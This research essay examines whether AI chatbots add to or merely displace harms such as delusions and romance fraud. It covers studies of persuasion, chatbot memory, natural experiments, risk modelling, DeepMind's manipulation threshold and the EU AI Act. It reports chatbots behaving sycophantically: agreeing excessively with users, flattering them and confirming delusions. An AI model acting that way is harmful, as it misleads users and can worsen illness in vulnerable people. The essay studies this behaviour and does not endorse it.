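*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported larger effects. In one study, 471 people compared an iPhone advertisement that GPT-3 had written for extraverts with one it had written for introverts. People who were one standard deviation more extraverted had, on average, a 0.29 standard deviation stronger preference for the extravert version. Matching messages to personality worked for some traits but not for others, such as agreeableness.

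Much of the disagreement comes from what the two teams compared. Matz and colleagues mostly compared messages that suited the reader with messages meant for someone else. An extravert may dislike an advertisement written for introverts without finding one written for extraverts any better than a good general one. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalized arguments with strong general ones, which is closer to the choice a real persuader faces. The model also delivered the general arguments in conversation, so it could adapt to what people told it even without a profile.

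The outcomes also differed, since Matz and colleagues mostly asked how persuasive a message seemed, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether opinions changed. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one iPhone advertisement, people still rated it as more effective if it matched them, but matching had no detectable effect on how much they would pay. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on charity appeals, where changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but not consistently donations.

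The kind of personal data may matter too. After an earlier study found no benefit from tailoring messages to demographics, Teeny and Matz objected that psychological traits would have worked better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that age, race and party strongly shape political views and are what campaigns actually know about voters. The 2025 study tailored messages using people's own explanations of their opinions, and the gain was still small. It didn't test personality profiles, so it doesn't fully answer the objection.

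### Months of memory

Studies of single messages don't test what a chatbot can do after talking to someone for six months. It can use what it remembers to make an argument more appealing, as a tailored advertisement does. It can also return to a theory the person was developing last week, agree with it again and make the exchange feel like a friendship.

Memory seems to make some chatbots agree more with users. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, then asked several models for personal advice with and without that history. Adding a summary of the user increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the earlier conversation was artificial and unrelated to the user, so some of the effect may come from a long history of any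 kind.

In *PersistBench* (2026), switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, although about 30% of replies still failed. Both studies rated the chatbots' replies but didn't measure their effects on users.

Two trials have tested chatbot memory on people. Kirk and colleagues switched it on or off at random for about 2,000 people over four weeks. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 when it was on and 33 when it was off. Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging they found the chatbot or on their emotional and social health, but it made them see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend (by 3 points) and AI in general as more conscious (by 4.5 points).

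In the second trial, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people got relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot used summaries of earlier conversations, another used a questionnaire the person had filled in, and a third had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, by the same amount in all three groups. Memory also didn't lead them to accept impossible suggestions more often in a final task.

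There were hints of subtler effects. People disclosed more about themselves over time, and the increase was faster when the chatbot had memory. If this continued for months, the chatbot would have more personal information to use, which could encourage further disclosure. People also accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions at the end. The researchers didn't correct these exploratory findings for the number of comparisons they made, so some may be due to chance.

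Both trials are good evidence against a large effect of memory on ordinary people within a few weeks. They are much weaker evidence about delusions, because neither tested for false beliefs that a user and a chatbot had built up together. In a pilot, Akbulut and colleagues noticed the model making conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions before the main trial to prevent this. That was right for the participants, but it removed one way that memory of past conversations might do harm.

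The Human Line Project's reports can't be used to separate the effSects of memory and flattery by timing, since both changed in ChatGPT at about the same time. A company could isolate the effect of memory by delaying it for a random half of new accounts for six months while giving everyone the same model. Removing memory from existing users would be less informative, since suddenly losing a companion's memory may itself distress them. A third group could get an equally long but impersonal history, as in the artificial conversations that Jain and colleagues used. This would show whether any harm came from what the chatbot remembered about the user or only from the length of its context.

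## Testing whether AI adds harm or replaces human sources

If AI only replaces gurus, forums and fraudsters, AI-linked cases become more common but the total number of cases stays the same. If it adds harm, the total rises too. Suppose psychiatrists in one region admitted 500 people with delusions every year before chatbots, and 100 admissions a year are now AI-linked. The total would still be 500 if AI had only replaced human sources, and 600 if all 100 cases were additional.

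| What AI did | AI-linked | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced another source in all 100 cases | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Added all 100 cases | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Replaced another source in 70 cases and added 30 | 100 | 430 | 530 |
| Replaced 70, added 30 and averted 30 others | 100 | 400 | 500 |

If AI only replaced human sources of harm, the figures would be the same as if it made 30 people ill and kept 30 others well. A flat total can therefore show that AI has no net effect on the number of cases, but not that it harms nobody. The total also doesn't measure whether AI makes cases more severe, for example by lengthening hospital stays. The test works only if the total would have stayed at 500 without AI, which is the hardest part to check.

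### When household gas became safe

Household gas in Britain once contained carbon monoxide, and many people used it to kill themselves. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide, mostly in the 1960s. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides continued to increase in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

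That means about 2,290 people killed themselves with gas in 1963. If everyone who would have used gas had switched to another method, suicides by other methods would have risen by about that number. They rose by about 265, so on the simplest reading the displacement share was only 265/2,290, or 0.12.

In Scotland, by contrast, gas suicides fell from 4.21 to 0.21 per 100,000 between 1962 and 1975, but the total fell only from 9.10 to 8.16, according to the systematic review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*. Suicides by other methods must have risen by about 3.1 per 100,000, which is 77% of the fall in gas suicides. In *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew argue that this rise happened at the same time as the change in the gas supply but not because of it. They may be right, but by the same reasoning, an unrelated fall in suicides by other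 methods could have hidden some switching to those methods in England.

*The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group in both places, while suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly in some groups. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of reviews, reports that after changes to household gas, suicides by other methods rose in eight countries, fell in two and stayed the same in three.

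The gas story is more like making a chatbot less sycophantic than banning it, because people kept their cookers and only the danger was removed. It shows that a harm can depend on what is available, even when the person seems determined. But a suicidal crisis can pass within hours, so an obstacle at the right moment may save a life, whereas someone whose delusion develops over months has plenty of time to find another source of encouragement. Death certificates also record the method of suicide, but no national register records where a delusion came from.

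### When a new method arrived

Chatbots are a new source of harm, so a new suicide method is a closer parallel. *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) examines three periods when a new method became popular. The table shows changes in yearly suicide rates per 100,000 people.

| Period | New method | Other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household gas, England and Wales, 1919–35 | +5.1 | −2.2 | +2.9 |
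| Car exhaust, England and Wales, 1975–92 | +2.3 | −2.3 | 0 |
| A new method in Taiwan, 1999–2006 | +7.3 | +2.1 | +9.4 |

Among men, suicides by car exhaust rose by 3.7 per 100,000 and other suicides fell by only 0.9, so the total rose. Among women, other suicides fell by 3.9 while car exhaust suicides rose by 0.4, so switching can't explain most of that fall. The average for both sexes looks like perfect substitution because it combines a probable increase among men with an unrelated decline among women.

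In Taiwan, the total rose by 63.5%, but it had already been rising since 1992. Thomas and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new method added deaths or replaced other methods in deaths that would have happened anyway as the earlier trend continued.

They also estimate how many deaths the new methods added, by assuming that 30% of the people who used them would otherwise have lived. They chose 30% because suicides in England and Wales fell by roughly that much when gas became safe. But that fall was 30% of all suicides and nearly 90% of gas suicides, so their estimate of added deaths is probably much too low. It would be easy to make the same mistake with chatbots by confusing a share of all psychosis with a share of AI-linked psychosis.

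Displacement can also vary with age. When catalytic converters made car exhaust less toxic, total suicides in England and Wales fell. But *Changes in rates of suicide by car exhaust asphyxiation* found no overall change among young men or women, because more of them used another method. An estimate for the whole population could therefore be wrong for teenagers and students.

### Crime that moves and crime that doesn't

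Criminologists have tested for substitution by checking whether crime moves elsewhere when it is blocked in one place, for example with better locks. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects and found that crime usually did not move. When it did, this usually cancelled only part of the reduction in crime.

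The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that this review found displacement in 26% of the instances where researchers looked for it, and the opposite, a benefit that spread beyond the project, in 27%. The 26% is a share of tests, not of crimes, so using it as the displacement share for AI-linked scams would be a mistake.

Fraud may also be displaced more easily than burglary. A burglar stopped by a better lock has to find another house, perhaps on a street he doesn't know. A romance fraudster who lost his language model could return to his old scripts the same day, and a scam compound would still have its staff and phones. Displacement is therefore probably higher than in the crime studies, except among victims the compound could reach only because AI made conversations cheap.

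### What Ontario's psychosis figures could reveal

Psychosis was becoming more common among young people in Ontario long before chatbots. New diagnoses at ages 14 to 20 rose from 62.5 to 99.7 per 100,000 (University of Ottawa, *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis*) between 1997 and 2023 (2 Minute Medicine, *The incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth cohorts*). ChatGPT was available for only the last 13 months of that period, so it can't explain most of the increase.

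Nobody knows what explains it. The researchers mention drug use early in life, older parents and better detection as possible explanations. HealthDay (2026) reports that rates at ages 21 to 50 were stable or fell. It also reports that diagnoses of unspecified psychosis were 2.89 times as common in people born in 2000–2004 as in people born in 1975–1979, while diagnoses in the schizophrenia group were only 1.32 times as common. Doctors may be diagnosing people earlier, before the illness is clear enough to name, but this pattern doesn't prove it.

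An effect of chatbots would be detectable in these figures only if it stood out from chance variation. If Ontario has about 1.1 million people aged 14 to 20, a rate of 99.7 per 100,000 means about 1,100 diagnoses a year. A count like this typically varies by about its square root, which is 33 diagnoses, or 3%. One added case per 100,000, about Scott Alexander's strict estimate for all ages, would mean 11 more diagnoses, a third of the usual variation and too few to notice. Ten per 100,000, about his loose estimate for all ages, would mean 110 more, over three times the usual variation.

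Even ten extra cases per 100,000 could be detected only by someone who knew what the rate would have been without chatbots. The rate had been rising by an average of 1.4 per 100,000 a year. If that rise continued, the rate would reach about 110 in 2030 even if AI had no effect. It would also reach about 110 if the earlier rise had stopped in 2023 and chatbots had then added ten cases per 100,000.

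The Ontario figures cover only non-affective psychosis, so they also leave out psychosis that is part of a mood disorder, such as the manic psychosis Ms. A's doctors thought she might have had. In the Vanderbilt records, Bergson and colleagues found 28 patients whose psychosis seemed to have worsened because of chatbots, and seven of them had bipolar disorder with psychotic features.

### Sudden changes in what chatbots do

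Slow trends matter less when a chatbot changes overnight, because they would not normally make the rate of illness jump on the same day. Researchers call such a change a natural experiment if it affects some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their health. Several changes to chatbots nearly meet this definition.

| Event | Comparison group | Outcome to measure | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
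| OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, withdrawn within days | Users of other chatbots in the same weeks | Signs of delusion in conversations, emergency psychiatric visits | Too brief for most delusions to develop, and new memory features arrived that month |
| GPT-4o's replacement in August 2025 and retirement in February 2026 | In August, free users, who didn't get it back when paying users did | Relapses and hospital admissions | Losing the model may itself cause distress, and attached users are more likely to pay |
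| New memory features | Users who get them later | Strength of false beliefs, hours of use | Companies often change the model too |
| Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 | People aged 18 and 19 | Emergency visits for psychosis or self-harm | False ages and a move to other apps |
| Italy's block on ChatGPT in April 2023 | Neighbouring countries | Psychiatric admissions | Tools that get round the block, and few heavy users in 2023 |
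| Outages | The same hours in other weeks | Calls to helplines, posts in support forums | Too short to change the rate of illness |

No published study appears to have used any of these events to measure psychosis, hospital admissions or fraud losses. The closest studies examine what people post online or how much software they write.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist and about feeling attached to it began to rise around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before the flattering update. But the analysis allowed the trend to change direction only on the dates of twelve major releases, so a rise that began in April 2024, when ChatGPT gained its first memory feature, could look like an effect of GPT-4o. The study also had no comparison forum, and it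 makes no formal causal claim.

Posts are also a poor guide to how common something is, because people post about what upsets them. If worrying posts double, harm hasn't necessarily doubled. OpenAI has reported that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or emotional matters. But in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, at least 30.5% of the complaints Dai and colleagues counted on the forum involved emotional engagement.

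According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), users complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for those who paid. Researchers with OpenAI's data could therefore compare paying and free users who had used GPT-4o equally heavily before August. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) studied how a forum for people with AI partners reacted to the change of model. It measured the mood and subjects of the posts, which can show that people were upset but not whether anyone became ill or got better.

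Character.AI's rule has the cleanest dividing line, since 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds differ little except in what the app allows them to do. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) warns that the company enforced its age limits weakly and that users could easily sign up with a false age. This evasion makes the rule's effect smaller and harder to detect. Suppose 5% of 17-year-olds used the app and half of them lied about their age to stay on it. If leaving the app cut a user's yearly risk of an emergency visit from 400 to 200 per 100,000, the rate among all 17-year-olds would fall by only 5 per 100,000.

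Italy's block shows how quickly people get round a ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. They report that, for two working days, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release a piece of software. Their output then recovered, while the use of tools for evading internet blocks went up. Broader measures of programmers' work showed no significant change.

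Evasion may also have been a problem in *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of a national ban. It would be a worse problem in a study of delusions, because the people most attached to a chatbot would presumably try hardest to get it back.

### Losing a chatbot and never having had one

Natural experiments in which people lose access to a chatbot they had been using don't measure marginal risk directly, because the loss itself can cause harm.

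The companion app Replika provides the best evidence. In February 2023, after an order from the Italian data protection authority, Replika stopped its companions from engaging in sexual role play worldwide. Companions that had been affectionate partners now told users, "let's change the subject". De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) before the change to 63 (0.65%) after it. The share of negative posts also rose far more than it did over the same weeks of 2022, so the season can't explain the reaction.

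Posts per day also quadrupled, so some of those 63 may have come from people who seldom posted before. The search relied on a list of phrases, which also catches jokes and advice to others. When the researchers read 100 posts about serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, although 32 of those blamed the change in Replika. The posts are good evidence that the change distressed some users, but not of how many.

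Suppose a chatbot causes ten psychiatric crises a month in a city. A court orders the company to switch it off. The next month, those ten crises don't happen, but 25 people have a crisis because they have lost their companion. Researchers who studied only that month would find 15 more crises than before and could wrongly conclude that the chatbot had been protecting people. To avoid this mistake, they would have to follow the city until the distress faded, or study people who would have started using the chatbot if it had stayed available.

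Studying people who start using an AI companion avoids confusing its effects with those of losing one, but people who choose to start may already differ from those who don't. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Reddit posts of 3,451 Replika users from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. It matched these users with users of general chatbots, users of voice assistants and people who had posted about neither. Replika users' language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased relative to these groups, as did their language about grief and about other people.

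Matching on earlier posts can't remove the effect of something that happened just before a person joined. A man whose wife has died may install Replika that month and write about grief for the next year, whatever Replika does. The study also uses the date of a person's first post, not first use, as the starting date. Some people may have used Replika happily for years and first posted in February 2023 to complain that their AI partner had changed, in which case the study would measure the effect of losing a companion instead of gaining one.

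### Asking people what they gave up

A more direct approach is to ask chatbot users where they used to go. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey about using AI for emotional support, asks whether AI replaces support that people would otherwise seek from another person or a professional, adds to it, or is the only support they use. These distinctions matter because someone who has stopped calling a sister has lost a person who might have noticed that something was wrong, while someone who had nobody to call has not.

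To measure marginal risk, a survey should also list harmful alternatives, such as a conspiracy forum, a psychic or a spiritual group. The answers could replace the invented shares in the earlier example of what chatbot users would do without AI. Researchers might ask about the last three conversations that mattered to the user, since "what did you do before chatbots?" is likely to get a vague answer. But people are bad at knowing what they would have done, and someone with a delusion is unlikely to say that a guru would have served just as well.

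Browsing records can help test whether chatbots replace other sources. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used a panel of 45,386 American households whose browsing a market research company tracks. In 2025, ChatGPT sessions rose after February and conventional searches fell from March to July. Households that started using ChatGPT after its search feature opened to everyone cut their conventional searches sooner after starting than earlier adopters did. This supports the idea that chatbots partly replace search engines, though households may take up ChatGPT just when they have more to look up. The study also doesn't show what the lost searches would have found, and Masley's argument depends on those searches including ones that would have led to a mystical or conspiratorial community.

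People don't seem to have left forums in the same way. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 advice communities, on subjects such as law and computers, with 90 hobby communities where a chatbot is less useful. The study measured posts over the six months from December 2022 and the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. In 29 communities for grief, relationships and similar troubles, posts fell by a statistically insignificant 1.8%.

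The study's most useful lesson is to check whether a change attributed to ChatGPT also appears before ChatGPT existed. Ibrahim and Zaki ran their analysis on 66 earlier dates and found that communities for idle curiosity had already been losing about 18% of their posts a year, which matches the 18% fall measured after ChatGPT's release. The support communities had been growing by an average of 11% a year relative to the hobby ones, so their flat result could hide some people who switched to a chatbot. The flat result could also mean nothing, since the results for the earlier dates ranged from a 17% fall to a 27% rise. Anyone who claims that psychosis or fraud jumped when a chatbot changed should run the same check.

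If people kept using forums while they took up chatbots, they had more encounters in total, so replacement can't account for all of the AI use. But this evidence covers the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and people don't usually pick up delusions on legal advice forums. A better test would track conspiracy and spiritual forums, inquiries to cult information services, scam reports and AI use in each region. If cult inquiries fell most where chatbot use grew fastest, while AI-linked delusions rose by a similar number, AI would more likely have replaced other sources. If inquiries held steady while those delusions rose, AI would more likely have added cases.

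No published study seems to have linked cult inquiries to AI use. For scams, the FBI has counted AI-related complaints only since its report for 2025, so the share of complaints involving AI can't be compared with earlier years. Regions that adopt AI quickly also tend to differ in age, income and education, which affect who joins groups and who reports fraud. To separate any effect of AI from those differences, researchers would need several years of data from before chatbots, which a cult information service can't provide if it never kept monthly counts.

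## Combining the estimates and using the result

Nobody has measured what share of AI-linked delusions or scams would have happened without AI, so an overall estimate has to combine a few measured figures with expert guesses. The nuclear industry has long worked this way because it has few accidents to learn from. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to AI.

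### Estimating each step with and without AI

The method, from the research organisation SaferAI, breaks a harm into four numbers: how many people try to cause it, how often each of them tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage each success does. For romance fraud, these would be the number of fraudsters, the number of people each one contacts in a year, the chance that a target pays, and the average loss.

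Analysts first estimate each number for a world without AI, mostly from historical records, and a specialist reviews their figures. A panel of experts then estimates the numbers again, assuming offenders have an AI model of a stated ability. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. The experts discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates. Finally, a computer picks a value for every number from one expert's ranges, calculates the total harm, and repeats this many times with different values and different experts. This gives a probability for each range of totals, such as a 10% chance that yearly losses exceed $1 billion.

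Murray and colleagues tested the review of the no-AI figures by falsifying three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was one expert in a field with plenty of data. A psychiatrist would have much less data to help them notice if someone changed the displacement share for delusions from 0.6 to 0.3.

Cybersecurity is also the only field in which the method has been tested thoroughly. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack and estimated that the AI of the time increased the expected harm in seven of them. Nine experts estimated the effect of AI for one kind of attack, and disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attacks, than about probabilities. To cover all nine kinds, the researchers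 used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked for implausible values. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but hope that publishing them will show people where they disagree.

Murray and colleagues believe the method also suits harmful manipulation, because manipulation involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. Scams have all three. A delusion that builds up between a user and a chatbot has no offender, so the first two numbers would have to become the number of users and the number of conversations per user. The cyber experts also based their estimates on the hardest test problem a model could solve. That makes sense for hacking, which takes skill, but a chatbot needs very little skill to agree with someone, so estimates for delusion would have to depend on how a model tends to behave.

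### A worked estimate for delusion

Scott Alexander surveyed his readers about people they knew, and the results suggest about one AI-linked case per 10,000 people a year. That rate would give 100,000 cases a year among a billion chatbot users. The number that AI added depends on how many would have happened anyway, and we can use his 60 classified cases to make three simple assumptions about that.

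| Who would have fallen ill anyway | Share of the 60 cases | Added cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who already had a psychotic illness | 19 (32%) | 68,000 |
| Also people with another major risk factor | 38 (63%) | 37,000 |
| Everyone except fully psychotic people with no known risk factor | 54 (90%) | 10,000 |

The starting figure of 100,000 is weakly supported. Alexander's rate covers his respondents' acquaintances, whether or not they used AI. If only half of those acquaintances used AI, the rate among users would be twice as high, and there would be 200,000 cases among a billion users. But if half of the reported cases were false alarms, the starting figure would fall to about 50,000.

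The displaced shares are just as uncertain, because a history of illness doesn't prove that this episode would have happened anyway. A man who had been well for ten years might have stayed well for another ten. Someone with no known history might also have had the episode anyway, so even the 10,000 is not a minimum.

The last row of the table also differs from the other two because it adds 16 people who had odd beliefs but functioned mostly normally and had no known risk factor. There is no particular reason to think they would have developed those beliefs anyway. Calling them displaced effectively leaves out mild cases, and it would be clearer to say so and change the definition of harm.

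### Which input moves the answer most

The table leaves out cases that AI averted and displaced cases that it made worse. Nobody has measured either, so the following values are invented. Suppose 63% of the 100,000 cases are displaced, chatbots avert 5,000 other cases, and each displaced case lasts a month longer because of AI. Suppose also that an added or averted case lasts four months, the median in the Human Line Project's reports.

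The net-harm formula then gives about 32,000 extra cases (37,000 added minus 5,000 averted), or 127,000 months of illness. The displaced cases add another 63,000 months, for a total of 190,000. The next table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Range tried | Net extra cases | Extra months of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-linked cases | 50,000 to 200,000 | 13,000 to 68,000 | 85,000 to 400,000 |
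| Displacement share | 90% down to 32% | 5,000 to 63,000 | 110,000 to 285,000 |
| Averted cases | 20,000 down to 0 | 17,000 to 37,000 | 130,000 to 210,000 |
| Change in length of each displaced case | 1 month shorter to 2 months longer | 32,000 (no effect) | 63,000 to 253,000 |

The displacement share changes the number of cases almost thirteenfold but the months of illness only by a factor of 2.6, because moving a patient from "added" to "displaced" removes four months of illness from the total and adds one back. A sceptic who showed that nine in ten cases were displaced would have ruled out most of the extra cases but not most of the extra illness. If chatbots instead shortened displaced cases by a month, perhaps by persuading people to see a doctor, the sceptic's argument would be stronger than it looks from the number of cases alone.

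The result ranges from AI preventing 15,000 more cases than it adds, with every input at its most favourable, to AI adding 137,000, with every input at its least favourable. A simulation that treated the inputs as independent would make both extremes look unlikely, but the inputs are linked. For example, a looser definition of "AI-linked" brings in more cases and more people who were already ill, so the first two inputs tend to rise together. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out some such links. They also expect to underestimate risks in which a rare event causes most of the harm, and recommend modelling those separately. For chatbots, such an event could be a bad update to a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

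### A checklist for marginal-risk claims

Each question in this list catches an error that is easy to make with the evidence on cults, scams or chatbots.

| Question | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| What exactly counts as a case? | Counting an odd belief or a romance with a chatbot as psychosis |
| Out of how many people, and over what period? | Treating a weekly share of users and a three-year share of patients as the same rate |
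| How did the cases come to light? | Treating a support group's members, or fraud victims who happened to mention AI, as typical |
| Compared with what? | Presenting a difference from a leaflet or a neutral chatbot as a difference from a world without AI |
| How many cases would have happened anyway? | Counting every AI-linked case as added, or every one as displaced |
| What about harm that AI averted or made worse? | Counting only new cases |
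| Did anyone measure serious harm? | Treating a changed opinion or a bad reply as an illness or a lost house |
| Which model, and when? | Applying results from GPT-4o to models that behave differently |
| How far does the answer move if the weakest input changes? | Hiding a guess inside a precise total |

OpenAI estimates that 560,000 ChatGPT users a week show *possible* signs of psychosis or mania. If a campaigner says that ChatGPT makes that many people psychotic every week, the claim fails on the first question. Any product with a billion users will have thousands who are deluded, but an industry spokesman who concludes from this that chatbots do no harm is assuming a displacement share of 100%.

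### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

At least one AI company has a threshold that depends on marginal risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm without precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and still calls it exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, according to a footnote.

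Before releasing a model that has reached the manipulation level, the company must judge that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, and support that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment against this level.

The threshold covers only misuse, where someone uses the model to harm others. It would apply to a sect leader's recruiting chatbot, but not to Ms. A's night with ChatGPT. Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover models that might escape human control and weapons such as biological ones, but not manipulation.

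The framework gives no number for "severe", so we can't use it to decide whether 37,000 added delusions a year would qualify. Vague thresholds like this are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies on 65 criteria, and all of them scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the new version but criticises it for relying on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

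DeepMind's tests also measure outcomes much milder than severe harm. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says the company bases its model testing on nine experiments on policy, finance and health, and cautions that behaviour in a laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Someone still has to estimate how often a changed opinion leads to severe harm, and how often a human persuader would have had the same effect.

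### Significant harm in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The second covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

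The Act doesn't put a number on "significant" either. Under the European Commission's guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. According to the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended the harm. The guidelines also allow the first ban to cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. That might include some sycophantic systems, but a court would have to decide whether telling users what they want to hear is a manipulative technique.

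Article 5 uses a different counterfactual from marginal risk. Suppose a chatbot manipulates a woman into giving her savings to a sect, and the company proves that a human recruiter would have persuaded her to do the same a month later. Her loss is displaced harm, so it adds almost nothing to the marginal risk. But she made a decision she would not have made without the manipulation, so Article 5's ban would seem to apply. The wording suits her case better than a case of delusional belief, which may not lead to any particular decision.

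### The rising-baseline problem

The size of a marginal risk also depends on how much AI is already in the baseline. Suppose a country has 1,000 cases of some harm a year before AI. Companies then release twelve models, one after another, and each raises the number of cases by 4% compared with the models already available. Every company has a rule against releasing a model that adds more than 5%, so all twelve releases are allowed. After the twelfth, there are 1,601 cases a year, 60% more than before AI.

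*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns about this for models that anyone can download, since a company can't take them back once the total looks too high. Stelling and colleagues, who found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, worry that this could weaken standards across the industry. Google DeepMind uses both kinds of baseline. Its threshold compares a model with a world without generative AI, but when the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards.

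For a single release, it makes sense to consider that, because holding back a model that only duplicates what people can already get would protect hardly anyone. But it is a mistake to add up a series of such decisions and conclude that the total harm must be small. The philosopher Jonathan Glover described the same mistake in 1975, using the example of a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. If each bandit eats one villager's lunch, each has plainly done harm. If each instead takes a single bean from every bowl, no villager can notice the difference any one bandit makes, but the whole village still goes hungry.

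A moving baseline can also make a product look better than it is. GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o in the DelusionEval tests, so replacing GPT-4o with it would probably reduce harm. But GPT-5.4 might still cause more harm than having no chatbot.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. Developers could also report every result twice, once against the models already available and once against a fixed point such as the end of 2022. The fixed comparison will get harder each year as fewer people live without AI and other things change.

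### Responsibility for displaced harm

If most AI-linked harm turns out to be displaced, one view is that there is no reason to restrict AI. A ban would leave just as many people deluded, because they would find a guru or a conspiracy forum instead. Everyone else would lose a useful product, including people whom it might have talked out of a false belief or warned about a scam. Regulators with limited time could instead work on loneliness or untreated illness, which make people vulnerable to every source. On this view, AI developers are also no more to blame for a user's delusion than a television manufacturer is when a patient hears orders from the newsreader.

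The comparison with television fails if a chatbot tells a young man with schizophrenia that it really is sending him instructions. Even if he would have been ill without the chatbot, it has then confirmed his delusion, which its maker could have prevented.

People who would hold companies responsible also argue on practical grounds that harm is easier to prevent when it passes through a few products, because their makers can change them for everyone at once. In the middle estimate above, about 63,000 cases a year are displaced. If a safer model persuaded one in ten of those people to get treatment in time, it would prevent 6,300 cases, even though AI hadn't added any of them. Making household gas safe probably saved lives in a similar way, although the gas hadn't caused people's despair.

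Their moral argument is that you can't excuse a wrong by showing that someone else would have done it. A thief, for example, can't defend himself by proving that another thief was on the way. If two people separately start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have destroyed it alone, many courts hold both people liable. If the excuse were accepted, two companies with equally harmful chatbots could each truthfully say that their users would only switch to the other one, and neither would be held responsible.

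This argument applies only if the company did something wrong. A company that keeps selling a flattering model because flattery brings users back is more clearly at fault than one whose careful tests missed a rare failure. Even when a company is at fault, that isn't enough to decide what to do, since a ban might not reduce the harm.

Displacement is therefore a much better argument against banning a chatbot than against repairing it. A ban helps only if people would otherwise go somewhere less harmful, but the benefit of a repair depends mostly on how much the safer version would help the people who stay. Repairs would still drive some of the most attached users to a less careful product, and a chatbot that recommended a psychiatrist to everyone who mentioned hearing from God would insult many people who are mentally well.
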